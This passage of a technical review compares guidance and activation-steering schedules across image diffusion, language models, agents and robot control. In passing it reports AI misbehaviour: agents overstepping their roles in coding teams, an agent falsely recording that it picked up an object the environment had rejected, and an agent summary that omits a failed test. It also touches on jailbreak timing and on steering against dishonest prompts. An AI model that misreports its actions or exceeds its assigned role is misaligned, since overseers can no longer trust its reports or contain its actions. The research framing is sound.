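- Dividing by β(t) cancels the heavy weight on the noisiest steps.
- The factor √ᾱ_t shifts guidance towards steps where enough of the image is visible for the prompt to be informative.
- The factor 1 − ᾱ_t reduces guidance near the end, where small errors in the network's noise estimate have a large effect.

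Jiang and Ma describe the result as guidance focused on intermediate noise levels, but these come late in sampling. With the standard noise schedule and evenly spaced steps, the weight peaks 78 percent of the way through. The table gives the weights of five schedules that all average 9:

| Schedule | 10% of the way through | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Linear rise | 2.6 | 9 | 13 | 15.4 |
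| Straight rise and fall | 4.2 | 17 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Interval, middle 60% | 1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 1 |
| Distribution-Guided CFG | 1.3 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 14.7 |

So Distribution-Guided CFG resembles a rising schedule with a late drop more than it resembles a symmetrical peak.

Jiang and Ma first checked their formula on a toy problem with an exact answer. Ten points lie on a circle, and the condition makes four of them twice as likely as the rest. The predicted and sampled distributions differed by about 2 percent at most. The four preferred points should appear equally often, but at a constant weight of 9, the least common of them appeared a tenth as often as the most common. With a simplified version of their schedule that omits the factor 1 − ᾱ_t, it appeared 81 percent as often.

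They then tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with eight denoising steps. The results for Stable Diffusion XL show where the schedule helps:

| Schedule | ImageReward, weight 7 | ImageReward, weight 23 | FID, weight 7 | FID, weight 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.21 | −0.72 | 72.9 | 105.4 |
| Limited interval | −0.12 | −1.14 | 79.5 | 126.3 |
| Distribution-Guided CFG | 0.10 | 0.40 | 76.8 | 75.0 |

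At weight 7, constant guidance beats Distribution-Guided CFG on both ImageReward and FID. At weight 23, constant guidance fails badly but Distribution-Guided CFG does not. When each schedule uses its best tested weight, Distribution-Guided CFG doubles ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.42 but doesn't improve FID. On the two smaller models, the gains in ImageReward at the best weights are small.

Eight steps is also very few, and the new schedule's lead over constant guidance shrinks with more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at weight 23, its lead in ImageReward fell from 0.36 with eight steps to 0.05 with 32. Much of the harm from strong constant guidance therefore comes from combining it with large steps. The schedule is most useful to someone who wants both strong guidance and fast generation. On the same model, it reached an ImageReward of 0 in eight steps, while constant guidance needed twelve.

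### Learning a weight for every step

Chen and colleagues let an optimisation procedure choose the weights instead of deriving a shape by hand. They start by defining the images they would ideally get:

ideal probability of an image ∝ P(image) × P(prompt | image)^λ

A higher λ puts more emphasis on matching the prompt. Suppose two images are equally likely without a prompt, and the chances that they match it are 90 and 60 percent. With λ = 1, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second in the ideal distribution, and with λ = 3, it is 3.4 times as likely.

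Ordinary guidance, with γ in place of λ, does not produce this distribution, partly because it applies the exponent while the image is still noisy. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a clear match or a clear mismatch. If the exponent of 3 applies to the finished images, the average factor is (1³ + 0³)/2 = 0.5. If it applies to the noisy image, whose chance of matching is one half, the factor is 0.5³ = 0.125. Applying the exponent early therefore gives the image a quarter of the weight, which may help explain why strong early guidance narrows the results so much. The example leaves out the rest of the sampling process, which also changes the distribution.

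To bring the actual images closer to the ideal, Chen and colleagues minimise

−λ × (average log-probability of the prompt given the image) + (KL divergence from the model's unprompted images)

The first term rewards a match with the prompt. The second penalises straying from the range of images that the model produces without one. The procedure estimates both from the model's own predictions during sampling, and learns one weight per step as follows:

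1. Generate images with the current weights and record the path of each one.
2. Holding these paths fixed, estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the objective.
3. Adjust the weights by a limited amount and generate the images again.
4. Compare the real improvement with the predicted one, and allow a larger or smaller change next time.

The procedure doesn't change the diffusion model. It uses no real images and none of the scores that Chen and colleagues later report, so it can't simply learn to raise those scores.

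Their analysis also gives a reason to doubt a common way of designing schedules, which is to give more guidance where the conditional and unconditional predictions differ most. The size of that difference determines how much the match with the prompt improves with extra guidance, but not how much coverage falls, so a good schedule has to account for both effects.

The learned schedules changed shape with λ, so no single curve was right for every balance between matching the prompt and coverage. In one example, strong early guidance introduced a wrong structure that later steps didn't remove, and the learned schedule avoided this by using weaker early guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, the learned schedules matched prompts better than the other schedules at similar FID.

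The advantage is smaller when judged by FID alone. The next table shows the setting with the lowest FID for each schedule on two models that generate images from class labels. Accuracy is how often a classifier recognises the requested class, and recall is roughly the share of real images' variety that the model covers.

| Schedule | DiT-XL/2: FID | Accuracy | Recall | EDM2-S: FID | Accuracy | Recall |
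|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.79 | 84.9% | 0.704 | 5.27 | 88.6% | 0.717 |
| Limited interval | 5.33 | 85.2% | 0.715 | 4.81 | 89.6% | 0.747 |
| Learned | 5.29 | 85.7% | 0.691 | 4.83 | 90.1% | 0.743 |

The limited interval, which needs only a range and a weight, nearly matches the learned schedule on FID and has better recall on both models. On DiT-XL/2, the learned schedule has lower recall than even constant guidance. Learning a weight for every step mainly improves how well images match the requested class, with little or no gain in variety over the limited interval.

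### Where the image studies disagree

The studies agree that guidance should be weaker at the start, but not on what should follow. Part of the reason is that they judge schedules by different measures:

| Study | Preferred schedule | What it optimises or emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rising to the end | FID together with how recognisable the images are |
| Jin and colleagues | Strongest in the middle | ImageReward and diversity |
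| Jiang and Ma | Strongest about three quarters through | Quality and natural colour under strong guidance |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned for each model and balance | Matching the prompt while staying close to the model's range of images |

Only Chen and colleagues optimise their measure directly. The others choose a shape from theory or a short list and then compare scores.

The results for different peaks suggest that the best choice can depend on the measure. Of the peaks that Jin and colleagues tested, the latest was best for FID, while one before the middle was best for diversity. The latest peak is also closer to the rising schedules of Wang and colleagues, whose detailed comparison of all six shapes was smaller in scale. It used tiny images and weights of about 2, while Jin and colleagues used detailed text prompts and weights up to 9.

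Jin and colleagues also disagree with Jiang and Ma about the late steps. Jin and colleagues say strong late guidance is harmful because it removes variation in details. Jiang and Ma argue that constant guidance has too little effect late on, which can leave details unfinished. They reduce the weight near the end only because the network's errors matter more there. An experiment that varied only the late weight and measured both detail and variety could show how far each account is right.

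Results for limited intervals conflict more sharply. An interval improved FID over constant guidance in the tests by Chen and colleagues and at high weights on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it did worse in most of the tests by Jiang and Ma. Different settings probably explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues used weights of 2.1 and 2.5 inside the best intervals. Jiang and Ma had to match the total guidance of a constant weight, so an average weight of 23 became 37.7 inside the interval, with only eight steps.

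Diversity scores are informative only when the schedules being compared produce images of similar quality. On Stable Diffusion XL at weight 23, Jiang and Ma's diversity score was 6.7 for constant guidance and 4.7 for their own schedule, but the images from constant guidance were much worse. Jiang and Ma point out that distorted images can differ from each other in meaningless ways, which raises the score.

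### When the model generates tokens

Masked diffusion works on discrete tokens, which can represent text or pieces of an image. Training replaces some tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to fill them in. Generation starts with every token masked and reveals them gradually, in any order. A revealed token normally stays fixed, whereas ordinary diffusion keeps adjusting the whole image until the end.

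In *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that strong guidance is harmful while most tokens are masked but helpful later. They worked out exactly how guidance affects sequences of one and two tokens, then tested the resulting method on image and text generation.

The one-token case revealed an unintended effect. Existing methods multiply conditional and unconditional probabilities raised to powers, and the results don't add up to one. Their sum is

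Z = sum over tokens of p^γ × q^(1−γ)

where p is a token's probability with the condition and q its probability without it. With the usual schedule, the chance that the token is still masked at time t is t^Z, where t falls from 1 to 0. Suppose p is 80 and 20 percent for two tokens, q is 50 percent for both, and γ is 3. Then Z is 2.08, and the chance that the token is still masked halfway through is 24 percent instead of 50. Guidance has changed how soon the model chooses as well as what it chooses. If many tokens appear in the same few steps, the model has less chance to fit them to one another.

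Rojas and colleagues fix this with a one-line code change that rescales the guided probabilities to sum to one. Guidance then affects which token is chosen without speeding up the unmasking.

Their two-token formula separates the effects of early and late guidance. It divides generation into intervals, each with its own weight, and treats the result as a mixture of cases defined by when each token appears. With three equal intervals, both tokens appear in the first interval in one case out of nine, and at least one does in five out of nine. When the tokens appear in different intervals, the early weight affects the model's first choice, made without seeing the other token, and the late weight affects its second choice, which takes the first into account.

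This suggests why strong early guidance is risky. Suppose two openings are equally likely without the prompt but have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent with it. A guidance weight of 3 changes the split to 77 and 23 percent. If the model chooses the opening this way while everything else is masked, later steps can't restore the lost variety. If guidance starts only after the opening is visible, the split stays 60–40, and guidance helps the model choose tokens that fit both the prompt and the opening. The same reasoning supports raising the weight through the middle of generation, as more context becomes visible, although Rojas and colleagues' clearest conclusion is about the early and late phases.

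### Adapting the strength to the prompt

Another way to direct a diffusion model is to run several attempts at once and copy the promising ones. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TrailMix, which keeps the ordinary guidance weight constant and adapts how strongly it favours high-scoring attempts.

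TrailMix starts four images from different noise. After 10 and 80 of the 100 steps, it makes a quick eight-step preview of how each unfinished image may turn out, and scores the previews with ImageReward. It then draws four images to continue from, with replacement, so it may copy some and drop others. At the first of these checkpoints, an image with preview score s has a chance proportional to

exp(β × s)

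where β is now the selection strength and has nothing to do with the noise rate. At the second checkpoint, the formula also corrects for the earlier selection. Copies of the same image receive different noise afterwards, so they can still diverge. At the end, TrailMix returns the finished image with the highest score.

The adaptive rule uses the smallest β that brings the expected score up to a target of 1. Suppose the previews score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Their average is 0.8, so the rule sets β to about 1.05. The four images then have selection chances of 12, 18, 28 and 42 percent. If the average were 1 or more, β would be 0 at this checkpoint, and all four images would have equal chances. With a fixed β of 20, the best preview would almost always fill all four places.

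Gourabathina and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same amount of computation for each. The three benchmarks test whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. "Survivors" is how many of the four original attempts, on average, still have a descendant at the end.

| Selection strength | GenEval | RareBench | T2I-CompBench++ | Average | Survivors |
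|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 56.3 | 61.4 | 50.7 | 56.1 | 1.95 |
| Fixed, 1 | 55.2 | 61.4 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 2.59 |
| Fixed, 2.5 | 55.7 | 60.7 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 1.82 |
| Fixed, 5 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 47.1 | 54.2 | 1.41 |
| Fixed, 10 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 1.17 |
| Fixed, 20 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 47.3 | 54.5 | 1.06 |

The adaptive rule averages 56.1, compared with 54.0 to 54.5 for the fixed strengths. It only ties with the best fixed strength on GenEval and RareBench, so its advantage over a well-chosen fixed strength comes entirely from T2I-CompBench++. That advantage disappeared when Gourabathina and colleagues raised the target from 1 to 1.5, which lowered the T2I-CompBench++ score to 46.1 and the average to 54.3. A developer who uses the rule therefore has to choose the target well, though they no longer have to choose β.

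Strong selection discards most of the original attempts. At a fixed strength of 20, nearly all the final images descend from one attempt. The adaptive rule keeps almost two on average, because it selects less strongly when the model is already doing well. The weakest fixed strength keeps more, but the adaptive rule combines a fair number of surviving attempts with a higher average score.

Gourabathina and colleagues don't treat the number of survivors as a measure of visual diversity. Whether two attempts descend from the same one doesn't determine how similar they look. TrailMix also returns only one image per prompt, so a user would never see the variety among the final four. Testing whether adaptive selection makes a model's output more varied would require running the whole method many times on the same prompt and comparing the images it returns.

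## What carries over from diffusion to language models

The image studies mostly recommend weak guidance at the start, while the tests of prefix steering found that the first few tokens are often the most valuable to steer. These can both be right. Early choices shape the rest of the output in both kinds of model, but the studies had different goals, so their advice differs.

In the earlier example of two openings, a guidance weight of 3 turned a 60–40 split into 77–23, and a weight of 10 would make it 98–2. A safety test would count this shift as a success if the favoured opening refuses a harmful request. If the choice is instead between two layouts of a bathroom, the same shift nearly eliminates one layout, and the diversity score and FID get worse.

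Early guidance can also push an unfinished image outside the range of real images. A language model's output can't overshoot in this way because the model has to pick an actual token, so steering it toward refusal can at most make it write something like "I cannot". Strong activation steering can still push activations out of their normal range, so starting with strong steering has risks in language models too.

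The advice for image models may still apply to text when a developer wants variety. Someone steering short stories towards a cheerful tone probably doesn't want them all to begin the same way. Zhu and Zhu always chose the most probable token, so their tests of prefix steering couldn't show a loss of variety.

### Windows in which the model decides

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, offer a theory of how features of the final output become fixed early in both diffusion and language models. They call a short stretch of generation in which this happens a critical window. To find one, they add noise to a finished image or cut off the last tokens of a finished text, then let the model regenerate what was lost.

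Suppose a model writes stories about dogs, black cats and white cats. Someone cuts a black-cat story back to a point where it has mentioned a cat but no colour, and the model writes new endings from there. Because the animal is already settled but the colour is not, the new endings should all be about cats, with the same mix of colours as the model's cat stories in general.

The theorem makes this precise using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It has two conditions at the chosen cut:

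- Truncated black-cat stories are within ε of truncated cat stories in general.
- Truncated cat stories are at least 1 − ε² away from truncated dog stories.

The regenerated stories are then within ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2) of ordinary cat stories, where W is the ratio of dog stories to cat stories. With ε = 0.05 and equal numbers of dog and cat stories, the bound is about 0.09. The proof assumes only that each degraded version depends on the one before it, which is true of both adding noise and cutting off tokens. The bound does not apply if no cut meets both conditions.

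The location of the window depends on the kind of model. Li and colleagues analyse a masked diffusion model choosing between two equally likely texts that differ in d positions. When a share t of the tokens is masked, all d positions are hidden with probability t^d. This probability drops to half once 1.4 percent of the tokens are visible if the texts differ in 50 positions, and once 21 percent are visible if they differ in three. A left-to-right model chooses between the same texts at the first position where they differ, which could be the first word or the last line.

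In a jailbreak, the window is usually in the first few tokens, because safe answers open with a refusal. In a demonstration where Anthropic's Claude stopped coding and started looking at pictures of Yellowstone, the window opened in the middle of the run. Windows can also be wide. In a simplified model of solving a maths problem, Li and colleagues show that halving the difference between a strong and a weak solver makes the window about four times as long.

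In the first test of the theory, Llama 3.1 8B filled in five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". Over 10,000 generations, the chance of regenerating the same answers jumped as each choice appeared in the text, exactly where the theory predicted.

They then tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks, using 400 questions from each. They cut each answer at several points and generated 100 new continuations from each cut. An answer had a window if keeping slightly more of its text raised the chance of reaching the same answer by more than 50 percentage points. On the MATH benchmark, 42 percent of Llama's answers had a window, compared with 30 percent for Phi-3 and 17 percent for Qwen 2.5. Answers with a window were less accurate in every test, by 3 to 73 points.

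That gap doesn't mean that windows cause mistakes, because windows will be more common on hard questions. When a question is easy for a model, almost every continuation reaches the same answer, so there is no jump to detect. The test also shows when the answer becomes settled in the text, which may not be the best time to steer. Prefix steering can affect the format of a final line that the model writes much later, perhaps through the KV cache.

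### Guidance one token at a time

Sanchez and colleagues brought classifier-free guidance to language models in 2023, using a constant weight, γ. With γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6 to 81.3 percent, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56.0 to 52.7. On maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, low weights improved the format and accuracy of answers, while higher weights kept the format but reduced accuracy.

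Guidance on text can also promote absurd words. Suppose the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, a factor of 100. With γ = 3, its guided score is 0.00001 × 100³ = 10 before rescaling, compared with 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50 percent either way. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a threshold that excludes tokens with too low a probability under the ordinary prompt. Developers have not widely adopted guidance for running language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses it in training instead.

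The effect of a constant weight also changes during generation. In *SoftCFG*, Xu, Blaschko and Tiulpin (2025) studied models that generate images one token at a time, from left to right, and found that the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions almost vanished within images of 256 tokens. They attribute this to the growing distance from the condition, which appears only at the start.

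There is another possible reason. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that in high-dimensional diffusion, guidance acts only until the sample has committed to a class. After that, the two predictions agree, so guidance multiplies a difference of zero. Bayes' rule suggests that something similar should happen in text:

p(word | text, condition) / p(word | text) = P(condition | text, word) / P(condition | text)

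If the text already makes the condition 99 percent certain, adding the condition can multiply a word's probability by at most about 1.01. If the text makes it only 10 percent certain, the limit is a factor of ten. In either case, a word that contradicts the condition can still lose most of its probability. These limits are exact only if the model's predictions with and without the condition are consistent with each other, but they show that a small gap between the two predictions can be harmless.

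Guidance may fade because the text already satisfies the instruction, or because the instruction is losing its influence on the model. Only the second is a reason to raise the guidance weight. A developer could tell them apart by inserting a sentence that breaks the instruction, then measuring the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction again. If the gap grows sharply, the model can still use the instruction. This test is a proposal based on the guidance formula.

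Xu and colleagues change the unconditional prediction instead of raising the weight. In that prediction, they weaken the cached values of earlier tokens, especially those the model was confident about, so that guidance also favours consistency with the image so far. At first, the total change grew with the length of the output and guidance became unstable, so they made the reductions add up to one at every step. If three earlier tokens have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their values shrink by 45, 30 and 25 percent. On a standard image benchmark, the method improved the best model's FID from 1.37 to 1.27.

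Some left-to-right models change the weight during generation. The audio model in *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) lowers it gradually with position, the opposite of the rising schedules that often work for images. The reported tests vary the starting weight, so they don't show whether lowering it over the sequence helps.

Guidance may also help images for a reason that doesn't apply to text. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) generated images with three left-to-right models, always choosing the most likely token. Without guidance, the images were nearly a single colour, because both the conditional and unconditional predictions favoured repeating the previous token. The difference between the two predictions contained the texture, so guidance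 restored it. The researchers attribute the bias towards repetition to the many plain areas in ordinary images. Language models write well without guidance, and too much constant steering tends to make their text more repetitive.

### Steering diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which mostly use masked diffusion, are the closest link between the two fields. *ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) steers them with a reference text. At each step, the method masks the reference as heavily as the unfinished output, runs the model on both, and moves the output's activations towards the reference's. It averages over neighbouring tokens, which helps transfer the tone without copying the wording. On the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, it produced positive text 100 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the best competing method. Steering the early steps gave more control than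 steering the late ones.

Rojas and colleagues found the reverse for guidance in masked diffusion, where rising schedules improved FID and falling ones consistently made it worse. They tested schedules only on images, and their one text experiment, on maths problems, used constant weights. Both studies used masked diffusion, so the conflict can't come from a difference between diffusion and left-to-right generation. Much of it probably comes from the different measures, since the other study counted how often a feature appeared, whereas FID penalises lost variety.

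Results for text guidance are less clear. In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), guidance improved quality and reduced diversity, as it does for images. A guidance weight that fell during denoising reached higher peak quality than a constant weight, but it wasn't better at every setting.

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), the most detailed study of timing, used sparse autoencoders to track when topic, sentiment and style appear in four diffusion language models. In MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, half of the topic signal had appeared after 2 percent of the steps, and half of the sentiment signal after 23 percent. This would fit the masked-text formula if topic affects many more words than sentiment does. DREAM, built from a left-to-right model, formed all three features in the last quarter of the steps.

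Their schedule steers most strongly in the part of the process where a feature usually grows fastest. They call it adaptive, but they fix it before generation starts. It draws on a calculation in which a push of strength α_t at step t has a gain of s_t × α_t and a cost of ½ × c_t × α_t². For a fixed total cost, the best schedule is

α_t ∝ s_t / c_t

Suppose four steps have gains of 4, 1, 1 and 0 per unit of strength, and all have c = 1. A constant strength of 1 gives a total gain of 6 with a penalty of 2. The best schedule uses strengths of about 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and gives a total gain of 8.5 with the same penalty.

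The table compares this schedule with constant steering, each at its best setting, with results averaged over the three features. Control is a classifier's confidence that the text has the desired feature.

| Model | Constant: control | Constant: perplexity | Scheduled: control | Scheduled: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 86.3 | 89.1% | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 83.8 | 89.1% | 48.9 |
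| DREAM | 99.5% | 35.8 | 98.8% | 20.8 |

The schedule is clearly better on MDLM and DREAM, but on SEDD it also loses some control. When Zhou and colleagues steered several features of DREAM at once, the schedule no longer improved perplexity.

When the two methods had equal control, the schedule had better quality in 82 percent of comparisons. When they had equal quality, the schedule had more control in only 47 percent, perhaps because control had levelled off for both. At the same peak strength, the schedule did at least as well on quality in 97.5 percent, but this is weak evidence about timing because its total dose is smaller. For example, if one of eight blocks has weight 1 and contains 71 percent of a feature's growth, the average weight is only 0.18.

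Steering strength can vary across positions as well as steps. On 512-token texts, Avrahami and Nachmani compared constant strength with a wave that moved between full strength and zero. The wave cut perplexity from 142 to 82 but also reduced the share of positive texts from 72 to 50 percent. Its average strength was half the constant strength, so a weaker constant strength might have done as well.

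Newer methods adjust the steering to the unfinished text. *TRACESTEER* (2026) learns to set the strength from the denoising stage and the uncertainty of the previous prediction, to reduce false statements. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) argues that a fixed unconditional input doesn't adapt as the model becomes more certain about some words than others.

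### Where the analogy breaks

Ordinary image diffusion can correct a poor start until the last step. Masked diffusion usually can't correct one, but it can fill in the easy parts first and leave a difficult choice until it has more context. An ordinary language model writes its opening before any of the rest exists. If the opening is bad, later steering can only influence what follows, unless the program deletes text and tries again. Delaying strong steering is therefore riskier for a language model than for a diffusion model.

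Diffusion sampling also has a set number of steps, so a schedule can peak 78 percent of the way through. The length of a language model's answer usually isn't known in advance, and the 300th token might be the last or only a tenth of the way through. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) shows that activations in the diffusion language models LLaDA and DREAM track how far denoising has progressed. Subtracting the average activation for the current stage and adding the average for another can shift a model's apparent progress. If ordinary language models had a similar signal for how much of an answer remained, a schedule could use it, but this result doesn't show that they do.

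One peak may also be too few for a long text. Li and colleagues find that the number of nested decisions can grow in proportion to the length of a text, while in their diffusion examples it grows much more slowly or not at all. A story's genre can be settled first, then its hero, then the outcome of each scene, each in a separate window.

An agent also receives information that didn't exist when its run began. In standard image generation, the prompt is fixed and everything else comes from the model and random noise. A tool result can open a new window for steering at any point in an agent's run, and a schedule set in advance can't account for it. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a better approach for this case, although its documents are available from the start. On 200 questions, its method guided LLaDA more strongly when the document contained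 the answer and less when it didn't. An agent could judge each tool result in the same way, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Which lessons to keep

| Lesson from diffusion | For left-to-right language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength doesn't mean constant effect | Transfers | Measured in chatbots and left-to-right image models |
| Find the deciding window | Transfers | Windows measured in three models, but not steering inside them |
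| Compare schedules at equal dose | Transfers | A rule of fair testing, whatever the model |
| Strong early guidance reduces variety | By analogy | Measured in images, inferred for steered text |
| Steer most where the gain is largest for the harm done | By analogy | Tested in diffusion language models |
| Start weakly and strengthen later | Fails as a general rule | Prefix steering often works well |
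| Set a curve by the share of steps completed | Fails without a known length | Follows from how the models generate text |

The rule for dividing up strength is the most promising analogy. Its penalty is a KL divergence, which adds up over tokens just as it does over denoising steps. But in a left-to-right model, steering one token also changes later predictions, so each token's gain and penalty depend on what came before. The best evidence that the choice of tokens matters is still Eshraghi and colleagues' finding that steering off-target tokens works better than steering random ones.

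A direct test would be to find the windows in unsteered answers, then steer the same number of tokens at the same strength inside them, outside them and at the start. If steering inside the windows worked best only when they came early, steering only the start would be enough. Finding the windows takes a lot of compute, since cutting an answer at ten points and sampling 100 continuations from each means generating 1,000 continuations per question. A developer would therefore have to run the search in advance on typical tasks and look for a sign of the window that takes little compute to detect during generation.

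## Activation steering through whole agent runs

A long answer is a single generation, but an agent run consists of many. After each generation, a program carries out the action specified in the model's output and adds the result to the context. When the context gets too long, the program may replace it with a summary, and in some systems one agent hands its work to another. For brief steering to affect the whole run, its effect has to last through these breaks, or the program has to apply the steering again.

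### What survives from one step to the next

If a program steers only the first five tokens of a run, the second step can still attend to their altered keys and values, provided the server keeps the KV cache. But the tool result in between also receives attention, which leaves less for those five tokens. A single 5,000-token result would also take the run well past the roughly 2,000 tokens over which Xiang measured how a prompt's influence fades.

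A server may delete the cache to free memory while a slow tool runs, then process the whole context again when the result arrives. Some agent programs also remove the reasoning from earlier steps, so the model has to recompute everything that came after it. In both cases, text that the model generated earlier is processed again as part of the prompt. A program that steers only newly generated tokens won't steer this text, so the model will store unsteered keys and values in place of the steered ones.

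| Event | Words written under steering | Steered keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| New step, cache kept | Stay | Stay |
| Context processed again without steering | Stay | Lost |
| Context processed again with the same pushes | Stay | Rebuilt |
| Summary replaces the context | Only what the summary keeps | Lost |
| Handoff to another agent | Only what the message includes | Usually lost |

Losing the steered states may not matter if the text already shows the behaviour, but a formatting rule for the final report may not show in the text for 50 steps. The program can preserve the effect of such a rule by recording which tokens it steered and how strongly, then repeating the same steering whenever it reprocesses the context. A threshold rule that covers all tokens doesn't need this record because it computes each correction from the activations.

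A summary removes the steered positions, so the program can't reapply the earlier steering to them. Writing the summary may therefore be one of the most important steps to steer. If an agent leaves a failed test out of its summary, it can't report the failure later, even if it is steered toward honesty. A handoff to another agent has a similar effect, and if that agent runs on a different model, the old steering vector is useless.

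The closest evidence on unsteered re-reading comes from Herbster and colleagues, who steered models against a dishonest system prompt. On Qwen3.6-27B, constant steering raised the honesty score from 31 to 80 when it covered the prompt, but only to 45 when it covered just the generated tokens. They think steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the answer begins. If so, a program that doesn't steer tool results would not weaken a hostile instruction on a web page. The test didn't involve true re-reading, though, because the unsteered text was an instruction instead of the model's own steered words.

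### Small failure rates over many steps

If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a run of n steps has no failures with probability rⁿ. At 99.5 percent per step, a 200-step run has no failures with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

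For 90 percent of 200-step runs to have no failures, the model must fail no more than about once in 1,900 steps. A test of 400 single answers is far too small to establish a failure rate that low.

But failures are often not independent. Suppose 5 percent of runs involve a task on which every step has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the other runs never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.5 percent per step, but 95 percent of 200-step runs now have no failures.

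*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports data that show this clustering in teams of agents that write software together, where an agent sometimes does another agent's job. In 1,200 tasks, an unsteered team produced 987 contributions that overstepped a role, or 0.82 per task. If these had been independent, at least 56 percent of tasks would have contained one, but only 43 percent did.

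Some tasks may invite more overstepping, but one mistake can also cause the next. Yang and colleagues warn that an overstepping agent's output enters the shared context and can mislead the rest of the team. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a single-agent example. The agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. When the environment rejected its attempt to pick up the second CD, the agent wrote that it had picked it up, then repeatedly tried to put that CD in the safe.

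The best steering schedule depends on whether failures come from hard tasks or from earlier mistakes. If a few tasks cause most failures, a developer could steer runs on those tasks more strongly from the start. If one failure makes later ones more likely, preventing the first helps much more than one would expect from the average failure rate per step.

### Steering by a robot's measured position

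*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, June 2026) introduces CTRL-STEER, a method that sets the steering strength from measurements of the outside world. It works on models that take a camera image and an instruction and produce tokens that move a robot arm. The main tests used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, in simulated tasks with 900 steps.

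OpenVLA predicts each movement from the current observation alone. It keeps no cache from earlier steps, so steering at one step can affect later steps only by changing the positions of the arm and the objects around it.

Babu and colleagues selected ten neurons linked to words such as "up" and "forward". Earlier work had replaced the activations of such neurons with a constant α. CTRL-STEER instead measures the arm's height or speed at every step and subtracts it from a target to get an error, e_t. The simpler of its two versions is a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering:

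α_t = 4 × e_t + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + (e_t − e_(t−1))

The first term responds to the current error, and the second builds up if an error persists. The third weakens the steering when the error is shrinking fast. If the arm is 0.5, 0.4 and then 0.2 metres too low over three successive steps, the strengths are 2.25, 1.95 and 1.15, assuming the third term is zero at the first step. The program keeps α between 0 and 20.

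The second version is a small network, trained by reinforcement learning separately for each task. Its reward combines height or speed with task success.

The table averages the results over the four task sets of LIBERO, a robotics benchmark:

| Steering | Height: task success | Average height | Speed: task success | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
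| Constant, 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant, 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Strong constant steering ruined task performance, while both controllers preserved task success. But with either controller, the arm was on average no higher or faster than without steering. Babu and colleagues point out that these averages include the time the arm spends low or still while it grasps things, and they prefer a measure that adds up the arm's height above a threshold. The PID controller raised this measure by about 2 percent and the learned controller didn't raise it at all, while a constant strength of 10 raised it by 6 percent with the same task success.

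A second set of tests, on simulated pick-and-place tasks, gives better evidence for feedback. A constant steering strength of 20 raised the height measure from 39 to 48 but cut the success rate from 40 to 12.5 percent. The PID controller raised the height measure to 47 with a 46 percent success rate.

The timing matters in a task where the robot has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without steering, the arm stays too low and fails to place the mug correctly. With strong constant steering, it hits the top of the microwave. The learned controller lifts the arm on the way to the microwave, then reduces the steering strength while the arm puts the mug in.

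A PID controller would not do this. When the arm is low enough to enter the microwave, it is further below the target height, so the proportional and integral terms increase the push. The learned controller can make the exception because its reward includes finishing the task. Feedback on the steered quantity alone is therefore not enough when the right level of that quantity changes during the run.

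### What to measure for honesty or harmlessness

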